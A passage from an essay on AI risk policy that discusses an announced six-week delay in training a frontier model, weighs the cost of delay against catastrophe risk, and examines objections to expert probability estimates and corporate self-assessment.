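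Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence that a company can slow down somewhat on its own. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, so investors showed no sign of objecting, though other news may have moved the price. However, Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will judge the result itself.

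### What would delay cost?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but rejects stopping it as "both infeasible and undesirable." He thinks a halt would forgo great benefits and might let authoritarian states build AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A rough calculation shows how large those benefits must be to outweigh a catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, and that a general six-week delay would postpone this by six weeks. The delay would then lead to about 7 million deaths. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would cause about 1,150 times as many, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,150.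 If AI would save one million lives a year, the threshold would be about 1 in 70,000.

Given Quintin Pope's estimate of a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, even the costlier delay is worthwhile if it removes one-fiftieth of the risk. Someone who thinks the whole risk is one in a million should reject both delays, at least if they count only people alive today. The calculation doesn't require an exact probability, but it does require some reason to believe that six weeks would reduce the risk. If only one company waits, the benefits arrive almost on time, but the risk may not fall at all.

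### Are the probabilities invented?

Critics of such calculations object that nobody has data from which to derive a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk, argues that a large enough possible harm deserves attention even at a low probability. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and people who must choose have to work with rough expert judgments, since doing nothing is also a choice.

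The space shuttle's record supports some expert risk estimates over others. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The program lost two shuttles in 135 flights. But the engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, and no one has evidence that good about machines more capable than people.

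A second objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything, because somebody can always imagine a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging," after a story in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomically large reward in return. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer works only if the claims deserve some trust, because people can invent a probability of 5 percent to justify any precaution, or one in a billion to make any product look safe.

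Amodei objects to the question because he thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. This correction is useful, since whether a precaution is worth taking depends on how much it changes the risk, not on the risk alone. Amodei also believes the right choices can make the risk very small, but Mowshowitz says he asserts this more than he argues for it.

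### What each side would have to show

People who want near-absolute standards for AI would have to identify an irreversible failure and explain why smaller failures would not give enough warning first. They would also have to show that their precaution lowers total risk after rivals respond, and say what evidence would lead them to relax it. Without that last condition, a pause could become as hard to end as an old password rule.

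People who prefer to weigh costs against benefits would have to show that the yearly risk is falling, or that society will have time to notice trouble and stop. If they claim the risk is negligible, they need at least two arguments that would not fail for the same reason. They also have to say who would pay for a loss larger than the responsible company could cover.

A company that continues because its rivals do must also show that its presence makes the world safer. Anthropic promises to publish part of that case. When it relies on competitors' behavior to justify a high level of risk, its reports must compare its safeguards with theirs, and its board must approve the decision. Outside reviewers have to examine the reports only if they cover highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Williams and Freund say that for now the company will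 be "grading its own homework."
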